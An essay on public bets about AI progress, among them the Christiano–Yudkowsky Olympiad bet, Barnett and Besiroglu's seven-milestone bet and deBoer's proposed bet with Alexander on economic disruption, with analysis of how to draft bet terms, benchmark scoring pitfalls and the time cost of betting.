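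He added the second forecast because gold was a noisy test of his belief that machines would find the hardest and most unusual problems very difficult. A machine might win gold without solving any of those if one of the next four years' papers was easy. A commenter who had served on the jury of a similar contest thought, for example, that a program with dedicated methods for geometry and certain kinds of equation might have scored 35 points at the 2015 Olympiad while being nowhere near solving problem 6.

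They put up no money. The loser would give up some credibility, which Christiano measured in bits of "epistemic credit".

Christiano acknowledged that the Olympiad bet had little to do with the original argument. It couldn't test whether trends continue, because there was almost no trend in automated theorem proving, or whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because few people had invested in this one. He called it mostly a test of an intuition about a field he had never worked in. Its advantage over the other proposals was that the two bettors gave different probabilities.

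They also left the terms ambiguous. Yudkowsky had written about the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano meant an AI built before the contest in July. The question became a market on Manifold, and Christiano explained what he would accept in a comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad by the end of 2025?* The AI could write its proofs in ordinary or formal language, but only complete solutions would count. Its developers had to choose the system before seeing the problems, and couldn't make a hundred attempts and report the best. Christiano would have given 10% instead of 8% if companies had until December to attempt the 2025 paper, but the difference in deadlines turned out not to matter.

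### The July 2025 result

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that its experimental language model had solved the first five problems of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad and failed on the sixth. OpenAI reported a score of 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for a gold medal. Three former medallists marked OpenAI's answers for the company, and the Olympiad's coordinators marked Google's.

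Problem 6 was about combinatorics, so it was also the hardest problem under Christiano's rule. The rule had mattered more in 2024. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved that year's problem 6, which was about algebra, but problem 3 was about combinatorics and so counted as the hardest. AlphaProof didn't solve problem 3, and it also took far longer than the time limit.

So Yudkowsky won on the gold-medal question, and no AI did the thing to which Christiano had given a 4% chance. Under its rules, the market would resolve to yes if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. Manifold lists it as resolved, and a commenter on Christiano's post reports that it was resolved "with Paul confirming".

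### What the result was worth

Yudkowsky had given an AI gold medal twice the probability that Christiano had, so the win favours his forecast by a likelihood ratio of 2 to 1, or one bit of evidence. An onlooker who trusted them equally beforehand should now put 67% on Yudkowsky's forecast. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 92 to 84 in Christiano's favour, about an eighth of a bit, and the onlooker would have put only 52% on Christiano's forecast.

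Bets like this one are a slow way to find out who is right. If 16% was the correct probability, Yudkowsky would gain one bit of evidence 16% of the time and lose about an eighth of a bit otherwise, an average gain of a twentieth of a bit. He would need nearly 90 such independent bets before he could expect the evidence to favor him by 20 to 1. He gained a full bit from this bet because the less likely outcome happened.

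The second forecast adds nothing to the score because Yudkowsky didn't give a number to compare with Christiano's 4%. Even if he had said 8%, Christiano would have gained only slightly, having given the actual outcome a probability of 96% against Yudkowsky's 92%.

Even one bit may be too large an update when deciding whose picture of AI to trust. A commenter thought onlookers should shift by a factor of about 1.05 instead of 2, since neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky had put much work into the question. Christiano largely agreed and moved his remark about doubling Yudkowsky's weight to a footnote. The bet compared a few hours of thought by each man, and their theories of AI progress were only loosely connected to the answer.

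The way they found the question also weakens the evidence. Before the contest, Christiano called it adverse selection, because Yudkowsky had picked the estimate he disagreed with most. If someone gives rough guesses on thirty topics and an opponent chooses which one to bet on, the opponent will tend to choose the worst guess. But Christiano also attributed his likely defeat to public progress in AI mathematics, which had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected.

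The medal gave Christiano more evidence about AI than about Yudkowsky. He had written in 2022 that a gold would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, doubling the odds, and his probability of a very abrupt takeoff from 30% to 50%. He had added that he would change his mind somewhat less if an AI won gold in only some of the years and without solving the hardest problems, which is what happened.

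#### An unlucky set of problems

The research institute Epoch AI argued in *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) that the result revealed little about progress. Its argument relied on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, which run from 5 for the easiest problems to 50 for those he calls brutal.

| Problem | Subject | Rating | Solved by both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Yes |
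| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Yes |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Yes |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Yes |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Yes |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | No |

An Olympiad usually has two hard problems, but this one had a single very hard problem, rated 50 for difficulty, and the other five were rated 25 or lower. AI systems could already solve problems as hard as those five. In May 2025 Google had reported that its Deep Think model solved a problem rated 30 from the US national contest, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 the year before. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already on sale, solved problem 3 when testers gave it four attempts. So the Olympiad showed that the new models could solve problems rated 25 but not the one rated 50, which anyone following the field could have guessed. Epoch AI did see an advance in reliability, because the models had one submission per problem and produced five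 proofs without a logical gap.

This is a convincing argument about what the contest added to the evidence available in June 2025. The bet still stands, because Yudkowsky and Christiano made their forecasts more than three years earlier, when no system was close to this level. If AI could already solve medium problems by the spring of 2025, that too was faster progress than Christiano had thought likely. But the argument shows how much the outcome depended on which problems were set. If a second hard problem had replaced an easy one, the same models might have missed gold, and Christiano would have won his eighth of a bit even though AI was just as capable.

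### Why was it so hard to find a bet?

Yudkowsky's explanation is that where AI will end up is easier to predict than how it will get there. His defenders compare this to spaceflight. People could work out from physics that a probe would one day reach the Moon long before they could say when, or what rockets would be able to do in five years. Yudkowsky didn't claim to know what AI would do from year to year, but he thought Christiano was claiming to, since smooth progress is a more specific forecast than occasional surprises. He therefore wanted Christiano to list what smooth progress would look like, so that he could bet against the list without having a rival prediction for each item.

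Critics reply that someone whose view yields no near-term bets has earned no track record. They think Yudkowsky wanted Christiano to take all the risk and let Yudkowsky judge the results against a standard he hadn't written down. One of them argued that many hours of apparent willingness to bet don't count for anything, because people should get credit for predictions and not for trying to make them. Christiano made a milder version of this point during the talks. He said it was "fine and symmetrical" if he and Yudkowsky agreed about everything observable and differed only about AGI, but then Yudkowsky couldn't also say that experience had refuted Christiano's way of thinking.

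Christiano is right about this, but the same point applies to him. If both men expected current trends to continue for the next five years, five years of steady trends would support neither of them. The lack of bets means that Yudkowsky can't cite past successes as a reason to believe him, but it isn't evidence that he is wrong about AGI.

A list like the one Yudkowsky wanted could have worked if he had also given probabilities. Suppose Christiano had published twenty unrelated predictions at 90% each, and Yudkowsky, who expected more surprises, had given each 80%. If 16 came true, the result would favour Yudkowsky by 2.4 to 1, and if 18 came true, it would favour Christiano by 2.1 to 1. In either case, onlookers would have learned about as much as they did from the Olympiad, and the questions would have been much closer to the disagreement. Someone who thinks the future is unpredictable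 can therefore build a track record by assigning less confident probabilities than their opponent.

### An organized search

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies forecasting methods, tried the same kind of search with more people and a set procedure. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes the project as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. For eight weeks in the spring of 2023, 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics read each other's arguments, discussed them and made forecasts. The worried group were specialists in the subject, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments.

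The main question was the chance that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100. Over weeks of discussion, the worried group's median fell from about 25% to about 20%, while the sceptics' median barely moved, from 0.1% to 0.12%.

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds about the long run. One of the best was whether an organization that tests AI models, such as METR, would find by then that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Even the best crux was expected to close only about 5% of the gap, or roughly one percentage point.

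A short calculation shows why this is so difficult. Suppose a worried forecaster is at 20%, and would go up to 30% if METR found such a model and down to 15% if it didn't. To be consistent, she must give the finding a one in three chance, because a third of 30 plus two thirds of 15 is 20. Suppose the sceptic would stay near 0.1% either way. If he also gives the finding a one in three chance, both expect the gap between them to stay at about 20 points on average. If he gives it only 5%, he expects her to come down to about 16% on average, while she still expects to stay at 20%. So before the answer is known, they can expect a crux to bring them closer only if they disagree about how likely the finding is, and in that case they could also bet on it.

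## Writing terms for a bet about AI

Two people who give different odds on an event still have to describe it well enough for someone else to judge whether it happened. They need a proxy, a measurable event that stands in for what they really disagree about. They also need a threshold, a date, a source of data and a rule for settling disputes.

Nora and Tom's contract is weak on all of these points. Their proxy for "driverless lorries are coming" is one paid trip, which a company could make for publicity and never repeat. Nora would then win even if Tom was right about the freight business. The 100-kilometre threshold excludes a lorry that drives 95 kilometres between two depots every night. They set a date but no source, so if a company makes the trip in December 2030 and announces it in February, they could argue about whether that was in time. They also named no one to replace Ines as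 judge if she dies.

Terms for bets about AI are harder to write because many of the tests are only a few years old, people keep finding faults in them, and the companies that build the systems choose which results to publish.

### Seven milestones

In April 2022 a post on LessWrong gave a better than 30% chance that AI would reach extremely dangerous levels within three to seven years. Barnett and Besiroglu replied in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* with an offer to bet up to $1,000 that no more than one of seven listed milestones would occur. Anyone could take the other side at even odds with a deadline of 1 January 2026, or at 3 to 1 with a deadline of 1 January 2030. For the later deadline, the taker had to stake $3 for every $1 staked by Barnett and Besiroglu, and so would break even on average if the chance of at least two milestones were 75%.

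Barnett later went through the list and explained what he had got wrong.

| Milestone | Barnett's later comment |
|---|---|
| Over 80% on every task in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects | Guessing alone scores 25%, and the trend pointed to over 90% within a few years |
| A training run with over 10^30 operations, or on hardware worth $1 billion at cloud prices | Computing power for training was doubling every six months, fast enough to get there |
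| Over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems needed only routine methods |
| Over 80% on the competition-level programming problems in APPS | Incorrect programs could pass the tests |
| A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Christiano may have exaggerated the difficulty |
| A robot that washes dishes, unloads them and stacks them at close to human speed | He still thought they were right |
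| Tesla's self-driving software makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most people drive further than that in a lifetime, so the bar was lower than he had meant |

Two people accepted. Tomás B. put up $500 against Barnett's $500 on the 2026 deadline, and Nathan Helm-Burger put up $1,500 against Barnett's $500 on the 2030 one. Barnett said at the time that he would probably lose to Helm-Burger, but at those stakes he only needed a better than 25% chance of winning to expect a profit.

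The bet was worded more carefully than most. A video of the dishwashing robot would count only if it showed a malfunction rate below 1% and the time taken for at least ten dishes. If the bettors disagreed about it, they would email the first author of the paper or video for an opinion. For the training run, the bettors specified how to estimate the number of operations and which cloud companies' prices to use.

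#### What readers objected to

Most of the criticism was about the proxies. The original poster, who had by then retracted the post, worried that an AI that was extremely good at software engineering, but no better than current systems at understanding the physical world, might arrive before a robot that could handle dishes. Another reader didn't see why calculators should be banned when a real AGI could use one. Barnett answered that he would be baffled if AGI were imminent while AI still couldn't drive well, wash dishes or do math word problems.

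Other readers thought that Barnett and Besiroglu seemed to expect short timelines themselves, since they were giving even odds on impressive feats within four years. Barnett disagreed because he saw a huge gap between doing well on tests and transforming the economy. He had chosen tests because people who expect sudden change and people who expect gradual change both think AI will pass the tests before it reaches AGI.

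Readers also pointed out that the bet was at even odds, while the original post had given AGI a 30% chance. Barnett replied that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so anyone who gave AGI a 30% chance should give them a much higher one. That is reasonable if AI would have to pass these tests on the way to AGI, but his critics didn't accept this for the robot and car tests.

#### How the bet ended

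In June 2022 Google announced Minerva, a model that scored over 50% on MATH. The previous record was 6.9%. Barnett then downloaded the problems and read them for the first time. He had relied on descriptions by other people, including the researchers who made the test. He found many problems that an ordinary calculator program could solve. He also noticed that the old record belonged to a version of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, because nobody had properly tried anything larger. He lowered his estimate of his chance of winning to 50% for the 2026 deadline and 25% for the 2030 one.

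Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023 and Besiroglu on 23 December 2023, both more than two years before the earlier deadline. In his review, Barnett called the bet really bad even for someone with medium or long timelines, and said he was surprised that more people hadn't taken it. One reader wondered whether so few had taken it because people with short timelines didn't believe what they said. Barnett thought it more likely that few of them had looked closely at the tests either.

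His mistakes were mostly in the thresholds, and better legal drafting wouldn't have caught them. An afternoon with the MATH problems might have.

The structure of the list also worked against him. Suppose the seven milestones are independent and each has probability *p*. The chance that no more than one occurs is

(1 − *p*)^7 + 7*p*(1 − *p*)^6,

which falls to 50% when *p* is about 23%. Barnett and Besiroglu could have thought each milestone three times as likely to fail as to happen, and the even bet would still have been a bad one for them. People who write a list like this tend to check each item and find it unlikely, without working out the chance that two of them will happen.

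Losing the bet changed Barnett's mind about some things more than others. Over about two years, his median date for AI that scores very highly on college exams moved from around 2030 to 2025, and his median date for AI that radically transforms human life moved from about 2070 to 2047. A reader told him that he should now accept the original claim about three to seven years. But although the bet could have refuted that claim if few milestones had occurred, it couldn't confirm it, because the milestones could also occur in a world where AI takes decades to change the economy.

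### One system, two scores

A benchmark score depends on how people run the test. Barnett and Besiroglu settled several details of the testing in advance. For APPS, they counted only a system's first program for each problem, and that program had to pass every test case.

Testing and scoring rules can change the result of a bet. Suppose a system has a 60% chance of solving each problem at the first attempt. If testers allow five independent attempts and count a problem as solved when any of them succeeds, the system will solve about 1 − 0.4^5 of the problems, or 99%. It would then meet a threshold of 80% that it would miss with only one attempt per problem. Access to tools can make a similar difference. The way a bet combines scores also matters, since a system can average 88% on MMLU and still score below 80% in one of the test's 57 subjects.

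Faults in the test are harder to plan for. The APPS tests accepted some incorrect programs, which made the threshold easier to reach than it looked. Conversely, if 12% of a test's answer key is wrong, a system that solves every problem correctly will score 88% and miss a 90% threshold. The closer a threshold is to a perfect score, the more the bet depends on the quality of the test.

Barnett and Besiroglu also excluded any system that had seen the test questions in training. The rule is sensible but hard to enforce, because companies rarely publish their training data. A reader later pointed to evidence that MATH problems had leaked into training data. If the bettors had not conceded, they might have argued about data that none of them could see.

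A test can also fall out of use before a long bet ends. Once the best systems score close to the maximum, the test no longer distinguishes between them, and developers move on to harder tests. Someone who bets in 2022 on a score in 2030 may find that no one has run the test for years. After Minerva, an opponent offered Barnett a second bet on something harder than MATH. Barnett said he didn't know of any other good datasets.

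### Seventeen conditions

Official statistics avoid some of these problems, because governments collect them for reasons unrelated to any bet and publish them for decades. In February 2026 Freddie deBoer, a writer sceptical about AI, offered to bet Scott Alexander $5,000 that AI would not meaningfully disrupt the US economy in the next three years. Alexander writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and expects AI to transform the economy. DeBoer chose economic terms because he considers them "more-or-less objective and measurable" (quoted in Kling, *AI and the Economy*), whereas he thinks words like AGI let people change the criteria later.

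Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* reproduces his terms. DeBoer wins only if 17 conditions are all true on 14 February 2029. They include:

- unemployment of 18% or less
- GDP, after inflation, no more than 30% below or 35% above its level of February 2026
- productivity growth of no more than 8% in any year and 20% over the three years
- a stock market (the S&P 500 index) that has neither lost more than 60% nor gained more than 225%
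- a loss of no more than 45% of jobs among software developers, accountants, lawyers, consultants and writers together
- no single occupational category that has lost half its jobs, in the figures of the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS)

The rest cover inflation, profits, wages and inequality.

Most of the limits are extremely wide. GDP could grow by more than 10% a year for three years without breaking the second condition. The productivity limit is much tighter. If output per hour rises by 20%, GDP can rise by 35% only if Americans also work 12.5% more hours, so the upper limit on GDP adds very little to the productivity limit.

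DeBoer seems to have set the 18% unemployment limit by looking at past crises. According to TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), a summary of an interview with him, he started from a figure of 15% unemployment in the 2008 financial crisis. The official US rate actually peaked at 10% after that crisis and came close to 15% only in April 2020, during the pandemic. The error hardly matters with a limit of 18%, but it could have decided the bet if the limit had been 12%.

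Some of the terms are also less objective than they look. One condition is that "the Gini coefficient" stays below 0.60. This coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0 to 1, and economists calculate it for both income and wealth. It is around 0.5 for US income but already above 0.8 for US wealth, so deBoer would have lost at the outset if the condition referred to wealth. He obviously meant income, but he didn't specify it.

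#### The smallest occupation

The condition about occupational categories caused the most argument. The BLS sorts jobs into 23 major groups, such as healthcare support, and divides these into more than 800 detailed occupations. DeBoer's terms don't specify which level counts. One user on Manifold assumed that he meant the major groups. Another said that the BLS uses "category" for the narrower ones. This user gave interpreters and translators as an example of an occupation that current AI could already cut in half.

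Suppose each job category has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing half its jobs within three years for reasons unrelated to AI. The chance that at least one does so is about 2% with 23 groups and 55% with 800 occupations. In *zeshen's Shortform*, zeshen sided with deBoer on every condition except this one, because some categories are so small. A reader of deBoer's post suggested counting only categories with at least a million jobs, which would have fixed this problem.

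Even the major occupational groups can change for reasons unrelated to employment. A Manifold user noted that the BLS had expected healthcare support to grow by 23% between 2014 and 2024, but that it grew by 88%. Part of that growth came from reclassification, because in 2018 US statisticians moved personal care aides into the group from another one. A bet on occupations therefore needs a rule for how to count workers who are reclassified.

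#### Multiplying the prices

A second market, Manifold's *Will the US economy still be "normal"*, gives a separate probability for each of deBoer's conditions. In April 2026 the five lowest were 86%, 85%, 85%, 78% and 71%, the last for the occupational condition. If these five conditions were independent, the chance of all of them holding would be the product of their probabilities, 34%. Multiplying all 17 gives 8%, yet in late February the market on the whole set was at 61%.

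The gap between these prices exists mainly because the conditions are correlated. A depression that pushed unemployment above 18% would probably also break the conditions on the stock market, profits and white-collar jobs. These failures would mostly happen together, so counting them separately exaggerates deBoer's risk of losing. The two months between the prices don't explain the gap, because Manifold already had the two lowest conditions at 78% and 71% in early March.

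As a simplified example, suppose there is a 12% chance of an upheaval that breaks all 17 conditions at once. Without an upheaval, 15 of them are certain to hold, the occupational one holds 81% of the time, and the productivity one holds 89% of the time. Each of the 15 is then worth 88%, close to its actual price, while the occupational condition is worth 71% and the productivity condition 78%. The chance that all 17 hold is 0.88 × 0.81 × 0.89, or 63%, so prices like these can be consistent with 61% on the whole set.

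The chance that every condition holds can't be higher than the chance of the least likely one. A trading bot on Manifold argued that deBoer's chance of winning was 85% to 90%. That can be true only if 71% was much too low for the occupational condition.

Judging by the prices, deBoer's offer was better for him than even money, but by less than his wide limits would suggest. About half of his risk of losing came from one badly defined condition.

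#### What Alexander wanted

TBPN Digest reports that Alexander balked at three years and proposed ten, and that he and deBoer had not agreed on a bet. This account comes from an interview with deBoer, who saw the reply as a retreat. He thinks people make extravagant claims about AI and then fall back on longer timescales when somebody challenges them.

Alexander's own forecasts make the reply look more consistent than that. In *My AI Opinions* (June 2026), he gave a 25% chance that AI will be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2034. He expects a further delay before it does half of those jobs, with a 25% chance that the delay is less than three years and a 50% chance that it is less than ten. If the two stages are independent, the chance that AI is doing half of all knowledge work by February 2029 is about 6% at most. By early 2036, ten years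 after the offer, it is roughly 20%.

Smaller disruptions could break one of deBoer's conditions, so these figures are not Alexander's chances of winning. But they show that a three-year bet would not have tested most of what the two men disagree about. DeBoer's complaint is fair against anyone who predicts mass unemployment within a couple of years. Alexander published these figures four months after the offer, so deBoer couldn't have used them to choose a better date.

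### Winning for the wrong reason

None of deBoer's 17 conditions mentions AI, so a war or a new pandemic could cost him $5,000 even if AI had no effect on the economy. AI could also produce the fastest growth in living memory without breaking any of his limits. One user on Manifold refused to trade on the bet because either side could win even if events supported the other side's theory.

A bet about an AI market crash has the same weakness. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Marcus and Remmelt both expect AI to develop more gradually than people who forecast AGI by 2027 do, but they disagree about the companies. Marcus thinks AI products have found paying customers and will keep improving. Remmelt expects a crash by 2029 because companies are spending too much on data centres to run products that are becoming interchangeable. He thinks the crash will most likely begin with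 investors.

Marcus gives himself about a 4% chance of losing, mostly because something unusual, such as fraud or internal turmoil, could bring down one of the companies. If that happened, Remmelt would win without being right about data centres.

Adding the words "because of AI" to the terms would exclude events unrelated to AI, but someone would then have to judge the cause. Yudkowsky had the same worry about betting on economic growth. Marcus took a better approach by estimating how often an irrelevant event would decide the bet and including that in his chance of losing. If the estimate had been 30%, he would have known that he needed a different proxy.

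Remmelt also publicly offered to bet on a crash within a year, and admitted in the offer that he found a crash hard to define. He described the odds as 1 to 7, which implies a 12.5% chance. But the sums he named were $3,125 against $25,000, or 1 to 8, which implies 11.1%. Bettors can avoid this kind of mistake by writing down how much each side will pay.

### The lag before anyone knows

An AI system can have a capability long before the public finds out. OpenAI had GPT-4 by August 2022 and announced it in March 2023. Anyone who had bet that no such model would exist by the end of 2022 would have been wrong, but almost nobody could have known it on 31 December. Barnett and Besiroglu avoided this problem for MMLU and MATH by requiring a public document, so the date of publication counts. This helps whoever is betting against the technology, especially on a short bet, since a seven-month delay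 is a large part of two years.

The delay also made another clause hard to apply. A reader who wanted the 2030 side of the bet had asked for it to be cancelled if the major laboratories deliberately slowed down. When OpenAI revealed that it had spent months evaluating GPT-4, someone asked whether that counted as a deliberate slowdown. The reader wasn't sure, because OpenAI had built the model very fast and then waited to release it.

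Models can have abilities that nobody has looked for, so a low score on a neglected test may mean only that few people have tried. The record of 6.9% on MATH came from a small, old model, and a reader told Barnett that larger models probably already had much of Minerva's skill when he made the bet.

Economic statistics are also delayed. DeBoer wanted to settle his bet on 14 February 2029, the day his conditions had to be true. The US Census Bureau normally publishes each year's household incomes the following September, so the figures for 2028 would be about seven months late. The main BLS survey of occupations is even slower to show changes, because it combines three years of responses. If an occupation lost half its jobs in 2028, the published figures might not show the full fall until after the bet had ended.

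Bettors can avoid most disputes over late evidence by setting two deadlines, one for the event and a later one for evidence that it happened. A gap of six months to a year is reasonable for a capability that a company might keep secret. Both sides need to accept that anything revealed after the second deadline doesn't count.

### Exact numbers or a trusted judge

Caplan took a different approach in a bet with Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky thinks AI may change the world economy dramatically but doesn't know whether for better or worse. *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* sets out the terms. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, in any year through 2044, world output is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. These stakes imply a 17% probability that Karnofsky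 wins.

The bet counts output "conceptually, as opposed to officially", and Caplan himself decides whether it has plausibly reached either level. Karnofsky worried that AI systems might produce enormous amounts for purposes of their own, perhaps in space, and that official statistics would leave this out. Caplan promised to count it. He also named three people, in order, to decide who won if he or Karnofsky dies.

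Caplan judges the bet himself, which most people would hesitate to let an opponent do and which would be a bad idea between strangers. The low standard of proof partly reduces the risk of an unfair ruling, because Karnofsky only needs Caplan to find it plausible that output reached one of the levels. Caplan also cares a lot about his betting record, so an unfair ruling would hurt him more than losing $5,000.

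Exact terms reward people who look for technicalities. Alexander (2026) complains in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that prediction markets always trip people up by gaming their resolution criteria. Fixed numbers work well as long as the world still resembles the one in which the bettors chose them. A bet about whether AI will make the world unrecognizable also needs a person who can decide what the bettors meant by the numbers.

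### A checklist, with a bet to test it on

In August 2026 five people agreed on a bet whose terms do well on most of this checklist but badly on two items. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records the terms. The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $60,000 that, by the end of 2033, US output per person will grow by at least 15% within a year. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 that it won't, so the implied probability of such growth is 20%.

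1. **Look at the data before choosing the threshold.** For a benchmark, read a sample of the questions and find out who has tried it, with which models. For a statistic, look up its past extremes.
2. **Name the exact measurement.** The growth bet gives the table and code number of one quarterly series from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. It also fixes the population as human beings, in case official statistics ever count AI systems as people. For a benchmark, this means the version, the tools and the number of attempts.
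3. **Block the cheap ways to win.** If output fell by 12% in a slump and then rose by 16%, a simple annual growth rate would pass the threshold. The growth bet compares output with its highest level up to a year earlier, and by that measure it would have grown by only 2%.
4. **Work out the chance of the whole list.** At even odds and with independent conditions, someone who must be right about 17 things needs an average probability of 96% on each. Correlation lowers that figure, but a condition that adds only noise should go.
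5. **Price the irrelevant causes.** The growth bet is about AI, but its terms don't mention it, so a boom with another cause would also count. Growth of 15% in a year is so far outside US peacetime experience that this costs the sceptics little.
6. **Set a date for the event and another for the evidence.** The last quarter that counts is the final one of 2033, and the bet ends when the bureau first publishes its estimate in early 2034. If growth passes 15% sooner, the bettors settle immediately.
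7. **Decide what happens to near misses and revisions.** If a first estimate falls between 14.5% and 15.5%, the bettors wait for the bureau's third estimate. Revisions after settlement change nothing.
8. **Appoint a judge and a substitute now.** The growth bettors left this for later. They will have to agree on a neutral arbiter after a dispute has started, when each side will want a different one.
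9. **Write down who pays whom, how much and in what form.** The growth bet consists of three separate bets between pairs, with every sum adjusted for inflation. But nobody put money aside. If Ho loses, Albanie and Cohen have only his word and his reputation to rely on for $200,000.
10. **Show the draft to people who want to break it.** Manifold users found the flaw in deBoer's occupational condition within two weeks of his offer. He could have had the same help before he published it.

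Nora and Tom could repair their contract by requiring 50 paid trips in one calendar month, each of at least 100 kilometres on public roads in Germany, with nobody on board and nobody steering from an office. The month would have to end by 31 December 2030, and a German transport authority or two national newspapers would have to confirm the trips by 30 June 2031. If Ines couldn't judge, her editor would. Tom might then want better odds on no, since 50 trips are harder than one, and Nora would have to decide whether she had meant her 40% to apply to a single lorry.

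## What a bet costs in time and attention

Working through that checklist would take Nora and Tom more time than their bet justifies. With $400 in the pot, each expects to gain $60, which is worth 36 minutes of their time if they value it at $100 an hour. They could spend that long just deciding which transport authority has to confirm the trips.

People spend time and thought on finding, negotiating, defending, following and settling a bet. They write the stakes into the terms but don't record the hours, so onlookers easily forget this time when they ask why someone turned down a bet.

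### Where the hours go

Suppose a careful bet takes each side about five hours. The minutes below are only an illustration.

| Stage | Minutes per bettor | Who does most of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the offer | 15 | The person challenged |
| Researching the question | 90 | Both sides |
| Negotiating the terms | 120 | Both sides |
| Answering the public | 30 | Whoever has the larger audience |
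| Following events | 30 | Both sides |
| Settling | 15 | The judge, on top of the bettors' own time |

Some bets take much less time and attention. A reader of Econlib (2010) who worked on a trading floor described colleagues betting as little as 25 cents. Traders who sit together all day can agree on terms quickly and don't have to defend them to strangers.

Settling a bet can also cost more than the stakes. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a round-up of reactions to the non-profit's scenario of the same name, includes the terms of a bet with Jan Kulveit. In the scenario, AI takes over AI research and then improves very fast. Kulveit doubts that it will prove as accurate as one that the project's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote in 2021. Kulveit pays the team $800 if it has proved as accurate by April 2028, and otherwise the team pays him $100. The judges will come from a list of three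 people and the three best AI systems at the time. If all three people spent three hours comparing the scenarios, their time would be worth $900 at $100 an hour, as much as the two stakes combined.

### The break-even payout

Christiano and Yudkowsky put no money on the Olympiad, but suppose they had bet at 12%, halfway between Christiano's 8% and Yudkowsky's 16%. The winner would have collected both stakes, and each would have expected to gain 4 cents per dollar of that payout. Five hours at $100 an hour comes to $500, so the payout would have had to reach $500/0.04, or $12,500, for the expected gain to cover the time. Yudkowsky would have staked $1,500 of that and Christiano $11,000.

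In general, if each side spends *h* hours worth *w* dollars each, and their probabilities differ by *d*, a bet at the midpoint breaks even when the payout is 2*hw*/*d*. At $100 an hour, that gives:

| Gap between the probabilities | 1 hour each | 5 hours each | 20 hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | $10,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 |
| 8 points | $2,500 | $12,500 | $50,000 |
| 30 points (Nora and Tom) | $667 | $3,333 | $13,333 |
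| 60 points | $333 | $1,667 | $6,667 |

These figures don't include failed negotiations. If each discussion takes two hours and only one in five ends in a bet, a bettor spends ten hours talking for every bet. With a gap of 8 points, the payout would have to be $25,000 just to make up for that time.

Few public bets about AI offer winnings that come close to the value of the time and attention they take. The AI Futures Project's other early bet was with Diego Basch, at $100 a side, on whether AI will reach the level of a superhuman coder by the end of 2028. Even a bettor who was certain of winning could gain only $100, the value of one hour at $100 an hour. The bet between Marcus and Remmelt on an AI market crash is an exception. Marcus, an experienced trader looking for a profit, risked $25,000 to win $5,000. He gave himself a 4% chance of losing, so he expected to gain $3,800, the value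 of 38 hours. A reader asked why they hadn't bet $250 against $50 instead. At those stakes, Marcus would have expected to gain $38, the value of 23 minutes.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had a similar objection to small stakes. Vasco Grilo, who doubts that AI will soon cause explosive economic growth, had offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines. Greenblatt replied that this might be too small to be worth it. He suggested that Grilo pay him $50,000 immediately and get back $75,000 if AI could not automate the job of a typical senior software engineer by 2031. The repayment was roughly the original sum with 4.5% annual interest, plus a fifth.

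Leaving interest aside, Greenblatt stood to gain $50,000 or lose $10,000, so he would break even at a probability of 17%. If he thought the chance was 30%, he would expect to gain $8,000. If the bet were scaled down so that he stood to gain $10,000 or lose $2,000, he would expect to gain $1,600, enough to pay for 16 hours of his time at $100 an hour. A bet of that size is therefore too small only for someone who values their time much more highly, expects long negotiations or has an estimate close to the break-even probability.

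Greenblatt also doubted that making the terms precise was worth the time. Grilo answered that $50,000 was a large part of his savings, and that he too expected AI to do most software engineering by 2031. They learned in only a few messages that this was the wrong question for them to bet on.

### Why offers pile up

Making an offer takes much less time than evaluating one. Nathan Helm-Burger, who took the 2030 side of Barnett and Besiroglu's bet, heard the analyst Samo Burja say on a podcast that AGI might be 20 to 50 years away but wasn't coming in the next five. In *A bet for Samo Burja*, Helm-Burger offered $1,000 against $100 that it would arrive within five years, and linked to a Metaculus question to settle the bet. A commenter objected that the criteria weren't clear.

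To answer properly, Burja would have had to read the Metaculus question, work out how it applied to a five-year bet, and judge whether a stranger who had left a well-paid job would pay him $1,000 years later. No reply from him appears under the post, and he may never have seen it.

The odds were so generous that Helm-Burger needed a 91% chance of AGI to break even. If Burja put the chance at 10%, he could expect to gain $890, enough to pay for almost nine hours of his time. Someone who had read the offer and trusted Helm-Burger to pay couldn't easily cite the attention it required as a reason to refuse.

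Well-known people receive far more offers to bet than they can evaluate. Dourado wrote that people often bombarded him with belligerent or offbeat challenges to his claims, and he had less than a twentieth of Cowen's Twitter followers. He imagined that Cowen found it "somewhat exhausting". Someone who gets 200 offers a year and spends 15 minutes on each will spend 50 hours reading them. Spending five hours on each would take 1,000 hours, about half a working year.

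Dourado nevertheless thinks that onlookers can learn something from a refusal, because the expected winnings should often outweigh the drawbacks of betting. That inference is reasonable if the person has read the offer and the winnings would justify the time. Most offers to famous people probably go unread or are too small to be worth their time.

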